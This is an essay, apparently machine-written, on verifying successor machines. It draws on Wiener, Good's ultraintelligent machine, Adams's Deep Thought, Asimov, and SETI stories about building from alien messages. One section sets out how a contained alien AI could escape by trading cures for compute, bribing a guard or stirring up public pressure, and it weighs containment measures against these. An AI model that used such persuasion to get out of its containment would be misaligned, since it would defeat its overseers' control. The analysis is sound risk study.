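# Building successor machines whose purpose and outputs their builders cannot verify

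## What it means to build a machine you cannot check

A successor machine is one that an earlier machine made or helped to make, and that its builder intends to be more capable than the earlier one. The builder may be a person, an organisation or the earlier machine itself. Engineers normally judge whether a new machine is fit for use by asking what it is for, studying how it works and inspecting its output. If a successor is more capable than its builder, any of these methods can fail, and the builder must then decide whether to make it or rely on it without some of the usual knowledge.

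The problem is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described one side of it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits, and that this may make them both effective and dangerous. He allowed that people might always come to understand a machine's behaviour eventually, but perhaps long after it had finished its task. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, considered machines that design other machines.

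### Purpose, workings and outputs

A machine's purpose here means what it actually works toward, which can differ from what the builder intended or what a customer told the builder. A machinist who mills a steel bracket from a customer's drawing knows how a bracket bears a load and can measure every hole in it, but she may not know whether it will hold up a bookshelf or a gun. A builder can also be confident about the purpose and wrong. Wiener imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner wants profit, but the factory works toward making bottles, and he may be bankrupted by unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

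Not knowing how a machine works is far more common than being unable to check it, and is often harmless. Few people who press the square-root key on a pocket calculator could explain how the chip calculates the square root of 2 as 1.4142136. They don't need to, because they can check the answer by multiplying it by itself, which gives 2, to within rounding.

Finally, a builder may lack a way to check the machine's outputs, meaning anything it delivers that others may act on, such as an answer, a design, a piece of code, or a report on its own work. The programmers of a chess engine know that its purpose is to win, and they can read every line of its code. But when it gives up a rook for no visible return, they cannot tell whether the move is right without having an engine search further. This was already true of the checkers programs that Wiener described. Such a program scored each possible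 move by a weighted sum of factors, such as pieces gained and mobility, and played the move with the highest score. From time to time it went over its past games, looked for the weights that best distinguished wins from losses, and adopted them. The programmers had chosen the factors but not these weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this process, the program could beat the person who had written it.

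Knowing one thing about a machine can sometimes make up for not knowing another. The calculator's owner does not need to understand how it works because she can check its answers. The chess programmers cannot check the rook sacrifice, but they trust it, largely because they are sure that the engine works toward winning. Without that certainty, they could not tell from the board whether the move was brilliant, a blunder or a deliberate loss. Checking the output does not always make up for not knowing the purpose, however. The machinist can confirm that her bracket matches the drawing to a hundredth of a millimetre without learning anything about what it is for.

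### Verification and testing

Verifying a property means showing that it holds in every case a given statement covers, whereas a tester tries a sample of cases and infers the rest.

Two players can fill the nine squares of tick-tack-toe in at most 362,880 orders, so a computer can check them all and confirm that a program never loses. Wiener used tick-tack-toe as his example of a game with a complete theory, in which a player can contemplate every possibility. Checkers and chess had no such theory in 1960, and chess still has none.

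Builders can sometimes verify a machine without testing every case. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take nearly 600 years. A mathematical proof about the circuit's design can show that it multiplies every pair correctly.

Where neither route is open, the builder tests the machine. Suppose that it fails on an unknown fraction *p* of cases and that a tester draws *n* cases at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after a thousand trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, a machine that makes a million decisions a day would make three thousand bad ones.

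Even that figure depends on the tests resembling the machine's actual use. Wiener gives the example of a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Its makers would have to train it on a war game, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity already. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice national survival. More trials of the same game would not expose the flaw, and neither would a proof that the machine always wins, because the proof would use the same rules for victory. Verification can show that a statement holds in every case it covers, but someone still has to judge whether it was the right statement to prove.

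### When checking is easier than producing

A builder who cannot do a machine's work may still be able to check it. For example, someone looking for the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order will fail 22 times before reaching 83, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes a single multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers grow. For a suitably chosen number of six hundred digits, no known method on ordinary computers finds the factors in any useful time, while multiplying them takes a fraction of a second. Similarly, a hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking a solution only requires looking over nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes and comparing the grid with the printed clues.

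In both examples the checker can be less able than the producer and need not trust it at all, because a correct factorisation is correct even if it comes from a malicious machine. Such tasks are therefore very attractive to a builder who knows nothing about the successor's purpose or workings.

However, the advantage depends on the exact claim in the machine's output. If the claim is that a Sudoku has no solution, there is no completed grid to check, so the checker must repeat the search or ask for a proof, which may be long. In chess, a player can often confirm a forced mate in two by going through the replies, but the claim that a move is the best on the board covers every alternative.

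Some outputs are even harder to check. One dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, so anyone judging such forecasts needs many of them and has to wait for the outcomes. Strategies are harder still, because their merit depends on the opponent. In Wiener's account, Nelson's boldness at sea rested on his estimate of how inexperienced the continental navies were. The same boldness might have been folly against an ideal opponent. An officer checking the plan beforehand would have had to make the same estimate, with no rule to check it against.

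### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) follows the researcher Jan Leike in placing tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

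Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Almost anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, though hardly anyone could write down the rule. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Scattered mistakes tend to cancel out when more people look, but systematic ones do not, because people share them.

Some data show how far a builder can rely on expert judgement. The AI company Anthropic assembled 92 pairs of research proposals in AI safety, each labelled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Although the company concentrated on cases where people could agree, it estimates that human researchers match the labels only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is one narrow kind of judgement, and I would not expect the figure to apply to others, but these are experts judging work in their own field. Joe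 Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes a related distinction within alignment research, the effort to make AI systems work toward what their developers intend. He is fairly hopeful about checking the parts that resemble ordinary experimental science, but less hopeful about conceptual work, which is checked mainly by people thinking about it.

Science has made progress for centuries despite relying on fuzzy judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to drop it. Bowkis and colleagues use the episode to show both how badly a whole field can judge and how later work can correct it. They argue that for AI, this kind of correction requires failures to be safe. The wrong theory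 of light harmed nobody, but researchers cannot put an advanced AI system where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does. They have to study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much those reveal about the real system. If they wrongly conclude that the system is safe, it may be released before anyone corrects the mistake. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin of the UK's AI Security Institute calls tasks like this "unsafe to verify".

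### Good's argument and its proviso

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

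The step to the first better machine almost follows from the definition, but teams build computers, and a machine that surpasses any single person does not automatically surpass a team. The explosion also requires that each machine be better than the last at design in particular, and that the gains not dwindle from one generation to the next. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is stronger than the definition warrants. His timing was also poor, as he had guessed 1978 in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962).

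People who quote Good often leave out the condition at the end, as the documentary maker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Salvaggio (2026) still does so in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on AI systems that now help to write their successors' code, by ending the quotation one sentence too soon. Good set similar conditions in earlier work. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he was concerned with the machines' purpose. He wrote that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1962 he turned to their outputs, writing that the machines would be a great help provided that their suggestions were "sensible". The 1965 condition requires both that the machine have the right disposition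 and that its advice be correct.

The proviso helps only if people can check what the machine tells them, because its advice is itself an output. Suppose the machine delivers a plan for its own control. The plan is good if the machine is docile and has made no mistake, but bad if it is docile and mistaken. If the machine works toward something else, the plan may contain a flaw that serves that other purpose. All three plans could look the same to the people reading them, and testing a plan on the machine may be dangerous if the plan fails.

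A control plan might be like a factorisation, too hard for people to find but possible for them to check, in which case even an untrustworthy machine could supply a usable one. Or people might have independent grounds for believing the machine is docile, though those grounds are worth little if they rest on the machine's own reports. I find the first possibility more promising, but Good's argument doesn't show that the plan would be checkable, and one of his own remarks suggests it would not be. In a 1962 note, Good proposed that people would tend to say a machine had made a judgement when it reached a decision whose logic its designers and programmers did not fully understand. An ultraintelligent machine's advice on how to control it would very likely be a judgement in this sense.

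The proviso also covers only the first machine. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. A plan for controlling the first machine might not work on the second, and if people cannot assess the second themselves, they will have to ask the first about it. By 1998 Good had lost his optimism, though for a different reason. He had opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In a biographical note that Barrat quotes, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines.

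### Four questions for any case

Whether the builder is a programmer, a government or a machine, the same questions bear on what it did or is about to do.

1. What did the builder know of the successor's purpose? It makes a difference whether the builder chose that purpose, heard about it from someone else or inferred it from behaviour.

2. What could anyone check? The answer may be every case, a sample, or nothing until the results came in. It also matters whether the property checked was the one that people cared about.

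3. Who did the checking? A weak checker can be enough for a factorisation. For a fuzzy task the checker's own judgement carries the result, and a checker that shares the producer's errors, or depends on its word, adds little.

4. Could the builder undo the act? An off switch is only part of the answer. Wiener compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may be perfectly sound but who cannot stand, because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. The operator may have the power to stop the machine and not learn until too late that it was time to use it.

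## Deep Thought and the Earth, a computer that designs its successor

Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* began as a BBC radio comedy in 1978 and became a novel in 1979. In one part of the story, a computer called Deep Thought gives its builders an answer they cannot assess, then designs a greater computer to make sense of it. Adams rewrote the story for each medium, and the versions conflict in places. The history of the two machines runs through three of the novels.

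### An answer without a question

A race of hyper-intelligent beings, tired of bickering about the meaning of life, builds Deep Thought to settle the matter. On the day they switch it on, two programmers tell it that they want the Answer. Deep Thought asks what the Answer should be to, and they say life, the universe and everything. It says that it can do this, that its circuits are now "irrevocably committed", and that the program will take seven and a half million years. The programmers ask whether there is an answer and whether it is simple, but not how anyone would recognise it.

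The answer is 42. When the programmers' descendants protest, Deep Thought replies that it checked the answer thoroughly and that the problem is they never knew what the question was. LitCharts' study guide to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* describes the original request as more a demand than a question.

Nobody can tell whether a number is the right answer without knowing the question. Anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 are the factors of 8,051, for example, but only if they know that 8,051 was the number to factorise. Deep Thought noticed that the question was missing within a minute of being switched on, but accepted the task anyway. It later checked its answer, but because it still didn't know the question, it could at most confirm that it had followed its own procedure correctly.

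Deep Thought cannot supply the missing question, but it offers to design a computer that can. In the passage that LitCharts quotes, it calls itself "not worthy to calculate" the new machine's merest operational parameters. This is odd but not quite contradictory, since a programmer can write ten lines of code that search for a large prime without knowing which prime they will find. Still, Deep Thought cannot say in advance how its successor will run. Its clients, who are less able than it is, pay for the machine with only Deep Thought's word that the design will work.

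The new machine also starts from 42, since its task is to find the question that 42 answers. If Deep Thought made a mistake, a perfect successor would find a question to fit the mistake. The two outputs would then agree, which would look like confirmation that 42 was correct.

### How the Earth fails

The successor is the planet Earth. Its living things are part of the machine, and its program runs for ten million years. The clients enter it as mice and experiment on the scientists who believe they are running the experiments.

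The humans inside the machine don't know what it is for. A computer can work without its parts understanding the calculation, as a pocket calculator does. But humans are the parts that could notice a fault, defend the machine or report its result, and they can't do any of that without knowing its purpose. Adams doesn't say why they weren't told, but perhaps the secrecy was necessary, because people who knew they were part of a calculation might behave differently and spoil it.

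Eight million years into the run, a spaceship from the planet Golgafrincham crashes on prehistoric Earth. It carries people the planet considered useless, including management consultants and telephone sanitisers, and they displace the native cave-dwellers, who were part of the computer. The program then runs with the wrong components for almost two million years without stopping or reporting an error, so a test of only whether the Earth was still running would not have detected the fault. The mice also seem not to notice, and later try to buy the brain of Arthur Dent, an Englishman who has escaped the planet, because they think it probably contains the question.

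Then a fleet of Vogons, a race of bureaucrats, demolishes the Earth to make way for a hyperspace bypass, five minutes before the program ends. Five minutes is about a trillionth of the total running time, but the machine delivers nothing until it finishes, so the sponsors lose everything. In the first novel, the Vogons seem not to know what the planet is. In *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), Adams makes the bypass a pretext and has the Vogons working for a group of psychiatrists who feared for their careers if the question became known. The two versions call for opposite precautions, because announcing the Earth's purpose might have prevented an accidental demolition but would also have shown the program's enemies what to destroy.

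The mice could start again, since planet-builders are already working on a replacement Earth, but they don't want to repeat the whole process. When Arthur refuses to part with his brain, they settle on a line from a Bob Dylan song, "How many roads must a man walk down?" In the dialogue reproduced by Shmoop, another study guide, one of them likes the line because it "sounds very significant" without committing them to any meaning. Shmoop points out that only these two mice will know the question is made up. After seventeen and a half million years of computing, they choose the question by how well it will be received at home. They can get away with this because nobody there could tell a computed question from an invented one.

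### Six by nine

In the second novel, Arthur is stranded on prehistoric Earth and tries to extract the question from his mind by pulling Scrabble letters out of a bag. They spell "What do you get if you multiply six by nine?"

For once somebody can check an output, with a single multiplication, and the check fails: six times nine is 54, not 42. But Arthur can't tell from this where the fault lies. Deep Thought's answer may be wrong, or the newcomers may have corrupted the program, which is the usual explanation. The Earth also never finished its run, and drawing letters from a bag may be a poor way to read a brain. Arthur concludes that something is fundamentally wrong with the universe.

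Some readers noticed that six times nine does equal 42 in base 13, where "42" means four thirteens plus two, or 54. Adams called this a coincidence and said he had picked 42 as a joke, because it was an ordinary, smallish number. The base-13 reading shows how someone can make a failed check pass by choosing the rules afterwards.

A question that matched the answer would not have proved much either, because infinitely many questions, such as "What is six times seven?", have the answer 42. Adams made a puzzle out of this in 1994. It showed 42 coloured balls and gave the answer, 42, but not the question. At least six questions fit, including how many balls there are and what number the barcode on one of them encodes.

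In the third novel, *Life, the Universe and Everything* (1982), an overdose of truth drug compels Prak to tell all the truth there is. He says that the question and the answer cannot both be known in the same universe, because they would cancel each other out and take the universe with them. The clients had worried about whether the output would be correct but had never considered whether it would be safe to have. If Prak is right, no improvement to the Earth could have given them what they wanted. A flawless run would have destroyed them, so the demolition of the Earth saved them.

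### "The Last Question"

Isaac Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956) describes a longer line of machines with a happier outcome. In 2061 two technicians ask their computer, Multivac, whether humanity could ever reverse entropy, the running-down of the universe's usable energy. It replies that it has insufficient data for a meaningful answer. Over the next ten trillion years people put the same question to five later machines and get the same reply. By the time of the fourth machine in the line, the Universal AC, each machine designs and builds its successor without human involvement. The last one finds the answer after humanity has merged with it and the stars have gone out, and demonstrates it, beginning with "Let there be light".

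People understand less of the machine at every stage. The technicians have a vague notion of Multivac's plan, while Jerrodd, a father on a spaceship some generations later, knows almost nothing about the computer that steers it. Later still, nobody can imagine what form the machine takes. *Insufficient Data for a Meaningful Answer*, a literary essay on the story, describes this growing alienation as incredibly slow and subtle. The machine's answers do not always reach people, either. When Jerrodd's daughters cry about the stars dying, he tells them that the computer has promised to take care of everything, and then destroys the slip of film with its real reply.

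Yet the purpose survives every handover, and the story does not fully explain why. People keep asking the question, which would remind a machine that had dropped it, but the last machine goes on working when nobody is left to ask. Asimov also has each machine's data and individuality pass into the next, which would preserve a record of the question but would not guarantee that the next machine works on it. The closest thing to a mechanism is a rule at the end of the story that the last machine may not release its consciousness until it has answered. Nobody in the story installs this rule or checks that each machine has copied it into the next.

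The question is much better than Deep Thought's, because anyone could see whether a dead star was shining again. But this only checks the final answer, not whether the machine is still looking for one. For ten trillion years the machines reply that they lack data. One of the later ones adds that it has been collecting data for a hundred billion years and will keep working on the problem, but a machine that had stopped long before could have said the same. The machines' success with other problems, including solar power, interstellar travel and old age, is good evidence of their ability but weaker evidence of what they are working toward.

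So only Asimov's choice as author guarantees that the machines keep their purpose. The reader can tell that they stayed faithful only because a narrator who can see inside them says so, and no builder has such a narrator. Asimov could have chosen otherwise, as he did in "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), where three leaders discuss how Multivac brought them victory and each confesses that he falsified his own part of the process.

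### What a story can establish

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued against reasoning from fiction in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). People would answer his arguments about AI by bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He thought they treated the films like historical cases from another planet, even though they did not believe them. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a blog post, reports similar unease about how common fictional narrative is in bioethics.

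One of Yudkowsky's objections is that stories don't use probability distributions. A forecaster can say that the hero has a 30% chance of carrying a titanium sword and a 20% chance of carrying a crowbar, but a novelist has to choose, and each choice makes the story more vivid and less likely. Adams's novels provide no basis for estimating how likely each of the Earth's four failures was, but suppose for illustration that each had an independent chance of 10%. Adams describes all four happening, which would have a chance of one in ten thousand. A builder would want to know the chance of at least one failure, which would be 34%.

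Novelists also choose events for their effect. Adams has the Earth destroyed five minutes before its program finishes because that is funnier than five thousand years before, so the timing isn't evidence that long computations tend to fail at the last moment. Yudkowsky allows that an author's choice can be some evidence of what the author expects, but a number Adams picked as a joke is almost no evidence of that.

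He also argues that most of the evidence needed to predict the future goes into narrowing the possibilities to a few worth considering. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely futures and each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, 98 bits reduce them to four, and two more identify the right one. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has therefore skipped nearly all of this narrowing and has no good reason to consider that possibility in particular.

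Yudkowsky also states the usual defence of citing fiction, which is that nobody claims the story is true and that its author has already done some useful thinking about the future. His reply, that storytelling and forecasting have different requirements, seems right. A better defence is that a story can provide a counterexample without forecasting anything. One coherent counterexample, however improbable, refutes a claim meant to hold in every case, such as the claim that a sufficiently capable successor can make up for whatever was missing from its builder's instructions. Adams provides one. If the clients never had a definite question in mind, a cleverer machine has no question to recover, and the clients cannot tell its guess from a correct result. The argument still works without the mice and the number 42, which suggests that it never depended on the fiction. Wiener's bottle factory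 and the passage about the hero's sword, which Yudkowsky made up to show what fiction cannot do, are invented cases of the same kind.

The defence has limits because writers can describe things that could not happen. A fictional counterexample counts only if there are independent grounds for thinking it possible, so Prak's self-cancelling universe establishes nothing. Asimov's story makes it conceivable that a purpose could survive many handovers, but it gives builders no method for achieving this. The story is useful for exposing the assumption that a machine that inherits its predecessor's memory will also inherit its aims.

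Yudkowsky thinks the most damaging effect of other authors' stories is that they stop people from using their own imaginations. Comparing two stories only partly answers that complaint. Deep Thought and Asimov's machines are all honest, so a reader who reasoned only from them would ask whether the question was clear and whether the machine would finish, but might never wonder whether the successor was secretly working toward something else. That suspicion comes more naturally in stories where people build a machine from an alien message, because they know nothing of the sender's intentions.

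## Building a machine from a message of unknown purpose

Astronomers have listened for radio signals from other civilisations since 1960, as part of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). Suppose they picked up a signal containing instructions for a machine. Engineers might be able to follow every step without knowing what the machine was for. Asking the sender would be impractical, because an answer from 100 light years away would take 200 years to arrive after the question was sent.

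### Three stories about a message

In *A for Andromeda* (1961), a BBC television serial by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the writer John Elliot, the builders have very little information to guide them. British scientists pick up a signal, and one of them, John Fleming, works out that it contains a design for a computer, a program for it to run and data for it to process. The blog Oikofuge summarises what follows as "So they decide to build it", and the decision involves little more than that. The reviewer James Nicoll is more forgiving. He points out that when the story appeared, people could reasonably think that civilisations too far apart to invade each other would have to settle for peaceful communication, and that one message could do little damage.

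The government builds the computer at a military base in Scotland. The computer produces instructions for making living cells and later a human embryo, which grows into a woman, Andromeda, who works for the machine. Fleming argues that the machine has its own agenda and that the life it is creating may not care about humanity's interests. His warnings fail because the machine is so useful. Andromeda designs missiles that bring down a foreign weapon over Britain, then an enzyme that heals injured cells. People can check that both products work, but a machine that planned to replace humanity would also supply working missiles while it still needed its hosts. Later the machine corrupts the enzyme formula, which makes a biologist and her assistants ill. Fleming destroys the computer with an axe, and Andromeda burns the copies of the message so that nobody can rebuild it. In the 1962 sequel, a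 company has already built a duplicate.

The builders in Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985) know slightly more. Their message comes from the direction of the star Vega and contains plans for a machine with five seats. They can guess that it carries passengers, but not where it would take them or whether they would survive. Opponents fear a Trojan horse or a doomsday device. Supporters reply that a civilisation so far ahead would not need humanity's help to destroy it. In the 1997 film, the astronomer Ellie Arroway compares the idea of an attack to people going out of their way to kill microbes on an anthill. A colleague asks how guilty people would feel if they did kill some. His question exposes the weakness in her argument, because senders with no wish to attack humanity might still harm it through carelessness.

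The governments in Sagan's novel build the machine, partly out of rivalry, and it works. Five travellers meet the senders' representatives and come home to find that almost no time has passed on Earth and that their recordings are blank. Officials suspect a hoax. The travellers know what the machine was for, but they can't prove it to anyone else.

Stanisław Lem's *His Master's Voice* (1968) is the most sceptical of the three. Scientists on a secret Pentagon project use part of a neutrino signal to make a substance they call Frog Eggs, without learning what it is for. The mathematician Peter Hogarth and a colleague find that it may be able to move the energy of an atomic explosion to a distant place at the speed of light, which would make nuclear deterrence impossible. They keep this from the military while they investigate, and discover that the blast becomes harder to place precisely as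 the distance to the target grows, which makes the effect useless as a weapon. Hogarth takes this as proof of the senders' foresight, but he would have found the same thing if the effect had nothing to do with weapons, or if the signal had no sender at all, a possibility the project never rules out.

Hogarth and his colleague are the most careful builders in the three stories because they work with a small part of the design and investigate one specific danger before telling anyone. Their method would not help with a machine that does nothing until it is complete, such as Sagan's. It also depended on their willingness to deceive their employer.

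Hoyle and Elliot's machine turns on its builders, Sagan's does what its builders hoped, and Lem leaves the outcome open. Yet the builders have similar evidence when they decide whether to build. A rule against building anything from an unknown sender's instructions would have spared the British in Hoyle and Elliot's story a great deal of trouble, but it would also have prevented the journey in Sagan's.

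### Carrigan's argument and the firewall

Richard Carrigan, a physicist at the American laboratory Fermilab, thought SETI researchers were too relaxed about the danger from real signals. In *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004) he compared it to biological contamination from space, a remote but already recognised possibility, and suggested that signals might need decontamination too. He developed the idea in a 2006 paper. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006), his central point was that a sender can transmit large amounts of information at the speed of light using few resources, and that a message could easily be too large for its intent to be apparent.

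A signal carrying a million bits a second would deliver about four terabytes in a year, or roughly four million books at a megabyte each. Someone reading a book a day would need more than ten thousand years to finish. People would therefore have to use computers to read the message, and a computer can be attacked through the data it processes.

The usual objection, which Carrigan acknowledged, is that human computers are too idiosyncratic for an alien to infect. A virus exploits the details of a particular processor and its software, which a sender who had never seen a computer from Earth would not know. This is a good reason not to worry about merely storing a message. But the objection fails if the message also describes the computer its program runs on, as in *A for Andromeda*, because the receivers then make the program compatible themselves. They could even do this without building the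 hardware, by writing software that imitates the alien computer and running the program on that.

### Why Hippke and Learned think decontamination is impossible

The astronomer Michael Hippke and the physicist John Learned extended the argument in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018). They assume that if other civilisations exist, some will be good and some bad, and that nobody can know which kind sent a given message. They add that a hostile civilisation would need fewer resources to send a malicious message than to send battleships.

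They don't think every message carries a technical risk. One example they give is a practice message of 1,902,341 bits, which an astronomer set as a public puzzle. That number is 7 × 359 × 757, so a reader can try arranging the bits as seven black-and-white pictures, each 359 by 757 pixels. Once people see the pattern, they can print the pictures and study them on paper. The pictures could not infect a computer, though their meaning could still do harm, as could a short text threatening to blow up the Sun.

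Nobody could process a longer message by hand. A sender would probably compress a large message to save transmission time, and the instructions for decompressing it are a program, which might have billions of steps. The receivers would therefore be running the sender's code before they knew what the message contained. Hippke and Learned point out that even mathematical typesetting can hide a program, because TeX, the system many scientists use to print equations, is a complete programming language.

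Carrigan had suggested handling such a message on isolated computers. The two authors think isolation is not enough, and to show why, they imagine the strictest confinement they can. In their scenario, a message arrives with a greeting from friends and a "galactic library", an artificial intelligence that will learn human languages and answer questions. A small government group keeps it secret and runs it on a computer on the Moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to end the experiment.

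Hippke and Learned see no benefit in running the program without talking to the AI, but that conversation is the weak point in containing it. The AI might offer a cure for cancer in exchange for 10% more computing power, which seems a reasonable trade, and then propose another. The cure might come as blueprints for tiny robots that nobody understands. The AI might also make a private offer to a guard whose daughter is dying. If news of the experiment leaked, a public movement might demand the AI's release. They conclude that because the AI has some chance of escaping in every period, it will eventually get out, and that the worst outcome would be human extinction.

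That last step requires more than a nonzero chance of escape. If the chance were 1% every year, the AI would have a 63% chance of escaping within a century, and escape would become practically certain if the experiment never ended. But if the keepers improved the prison fast enough to halve the annual risk each year, the total risk would never exceed 2%. They could also run the program for an afternoon and then destroy the computer. Isolation can limit the risk, but nobody can measure how much an AI of unknown ability could achieve in an afternoon.

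Reports of the paper's advice vary. Universe Today wrote that Hippke and Learned want signals vetted or decontaminated beforehand, which seems to conflict with the paper's title. In the abstract, they write that a complex message would have to be destroyed "in the risk averse case". But they conclude that the risk is very small and the potential benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message. They are firmer that humanity should transmit pictures, music or a plain-text encyclopedia, but no code.

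### Does the argument prove too much?

Nobody can verify most ordinary software with certainty either. The mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. People still run programs from strangers every day. If uncertainty alone justified destroying a message, it would also justify switching off nearly every computer.

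Rice's result does not prevent people from showing that a particular program is safe, and often they don't need to trust the program at all. Once programmers understand the decompression instructions, for example, they can write their own version and run it with fixed memory and no connection to anything else. A malicious method could then at worst waste time or produce misleading data. So Hippke and Learned go too far when they say that the technical risks are impossible to assess for anything more complex than plain text or easily printed images.

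The artificial librarian is much harder to make safe. Its keepers would want to know that it could never talk a guard into releasing it, but nobody has defined that property precisely enough to begin a proof. They could avoid conversation by asking it only for the factors of large numbers. A simple program could then multiply the factors and show the guards only the correct results. That would yield some benefit while giving the AI little opportunity to persuade anyone, contrary to what Hippke and Learned assume. But the benefits they have in mind, such as new medicines, are harder to check. Doctors would have to try a cure on patients, and one successful trial would not show that the next formula was safe, as the biologist in *A for Andromeda* discovers.

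Their argument is therefore strong against running an unknown AI and talking to it, and weak against reading a message.

### What the sender's motive adds

People who receive an alien program know much less about its origin than someone who downloads a program from a stranger. The stranger is human, probably wants money or recognition, and may face prosecution if the program does damage. Thousands of other people may have run the program already. None of this applies to an alien program, and its author may also be far more capable than the people inspecting it.

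Guessing at the sender's motives establishes little about a message's purpose. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, observe that many discussions of contact assume a particular scenario drawn from the author's own hopes and fears. A malicious message would take few resources to send, which suggests how a hostile civilisation would attack, but not how many civilisations are hostile. Universe Today quotes the argument that societies have historically not fared well after meeting technologically advanced invaders. This argument assumes hostility by comparing the senders to invaders, and the historical invaders came in person rather than sending a message.

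The form of a message may be better evidence of the sender's intentions than any friendly words in it, since a hostile sender can easily claim to be a friend. Hippke and Learned advise humanity not to transmit code because the receivers could not check it, and a considerate alien might reach the same conclusion. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10 out of 1,000 senders are malicious and that all of them send programs, while only a tenth of the 990 friendly ones do. Then 109 of the messages contain programs, and 10 of those are malicious, so the arrival of a program raises the chance of malice from 1% to about 9%. A request to run a program should therefore make the receivers more suspicious than a picture would, unless they have reason to think that friendly senders are just as likely to make one, perhaps because programs are efficient.

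Even if the sender meant well, the machine could still do harm. The sender has probably never studied human bodies or societies, and a machine can do damage while working toward exactly what its designer wanted. In Norbert Wiener's example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner by making more bottles than he can sell.

### Destroying the message or publishing it

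More recently, Michael Garrett, an astronomer who chairs the SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics, has rejected the idea that people should leave a message unread (*Beyond the Beacon*, 2026). He accepts that running instructions nobody understands could be dangerous, but considers this one of the more speculative risks. He is more worried about what people on Earth might do, such as act on a mistaken translation.

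His account of how a discovery would unfold also suggests that destroying the message would be impractical. Astronomers would probably detect a simple signal first and notice only later, perhaps with better equipment, that it carried information. By then they would have told other observatories where to look, because they need independent observations to confirm that a signal is real. Once they announced it, anyone with a suitable antenna could record it. Hippke and Learned themselves acknowledge that a message can be contained only if it arrives once, in one place. A government that destroyed its copy would usually give up its own chance to study the message without preventing others from studying it.

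Decoding could be slow. In a public exercise called A Sign in Space, thousands of volunteers extracted a simulated alien message within days, but it took another year for anyone to decode the picture in it, a diagram of amino acids. Garrett expects that people would use AI systems to decode a real message, and warns that a system trained only on human material might produce a fluent translation that reflected its training more than the signal. Lem's characters have the same trouble without computers, and the novel repeatedly compares their signal to a Rorschach inkblot. This creates a danger for builders whatever the sender intended, because engineers working from a bad translation would be building a machine that nobody had designed.

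Other scholars have debated whether a government could monopolise contact with another civilisation, and some think this unlikely. Garrett replies that the content of a message would be worth having even if everyone received it, because the advantage would go to whoever decoded and applied it first. Large companies have the computers, the AI and in some cases the antennas to compete, and no obligation to publish what they find. Hoyle and Elliot anticipated this in their story, in which a government wants missiles and a company wants enzymes.

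Garrett still holds that openness should be the default and that secrecy is riskier than disclosure, although he grants that nobody can recall a message once it has spread. Openness does help with checking, because more readers will catch more translation errors. But if the message contains a dangerous program, one careless reader is enough to cause harm. If a hundred groups had the program and each had an independent 2% chance of running it despite warnings, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would run it. Secrecy would not solve this if anyone can record the signal. The remaining option is to agree on rules for running or building what the message describes, separate from the rules for reading it.

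### What the post-detection principles cover

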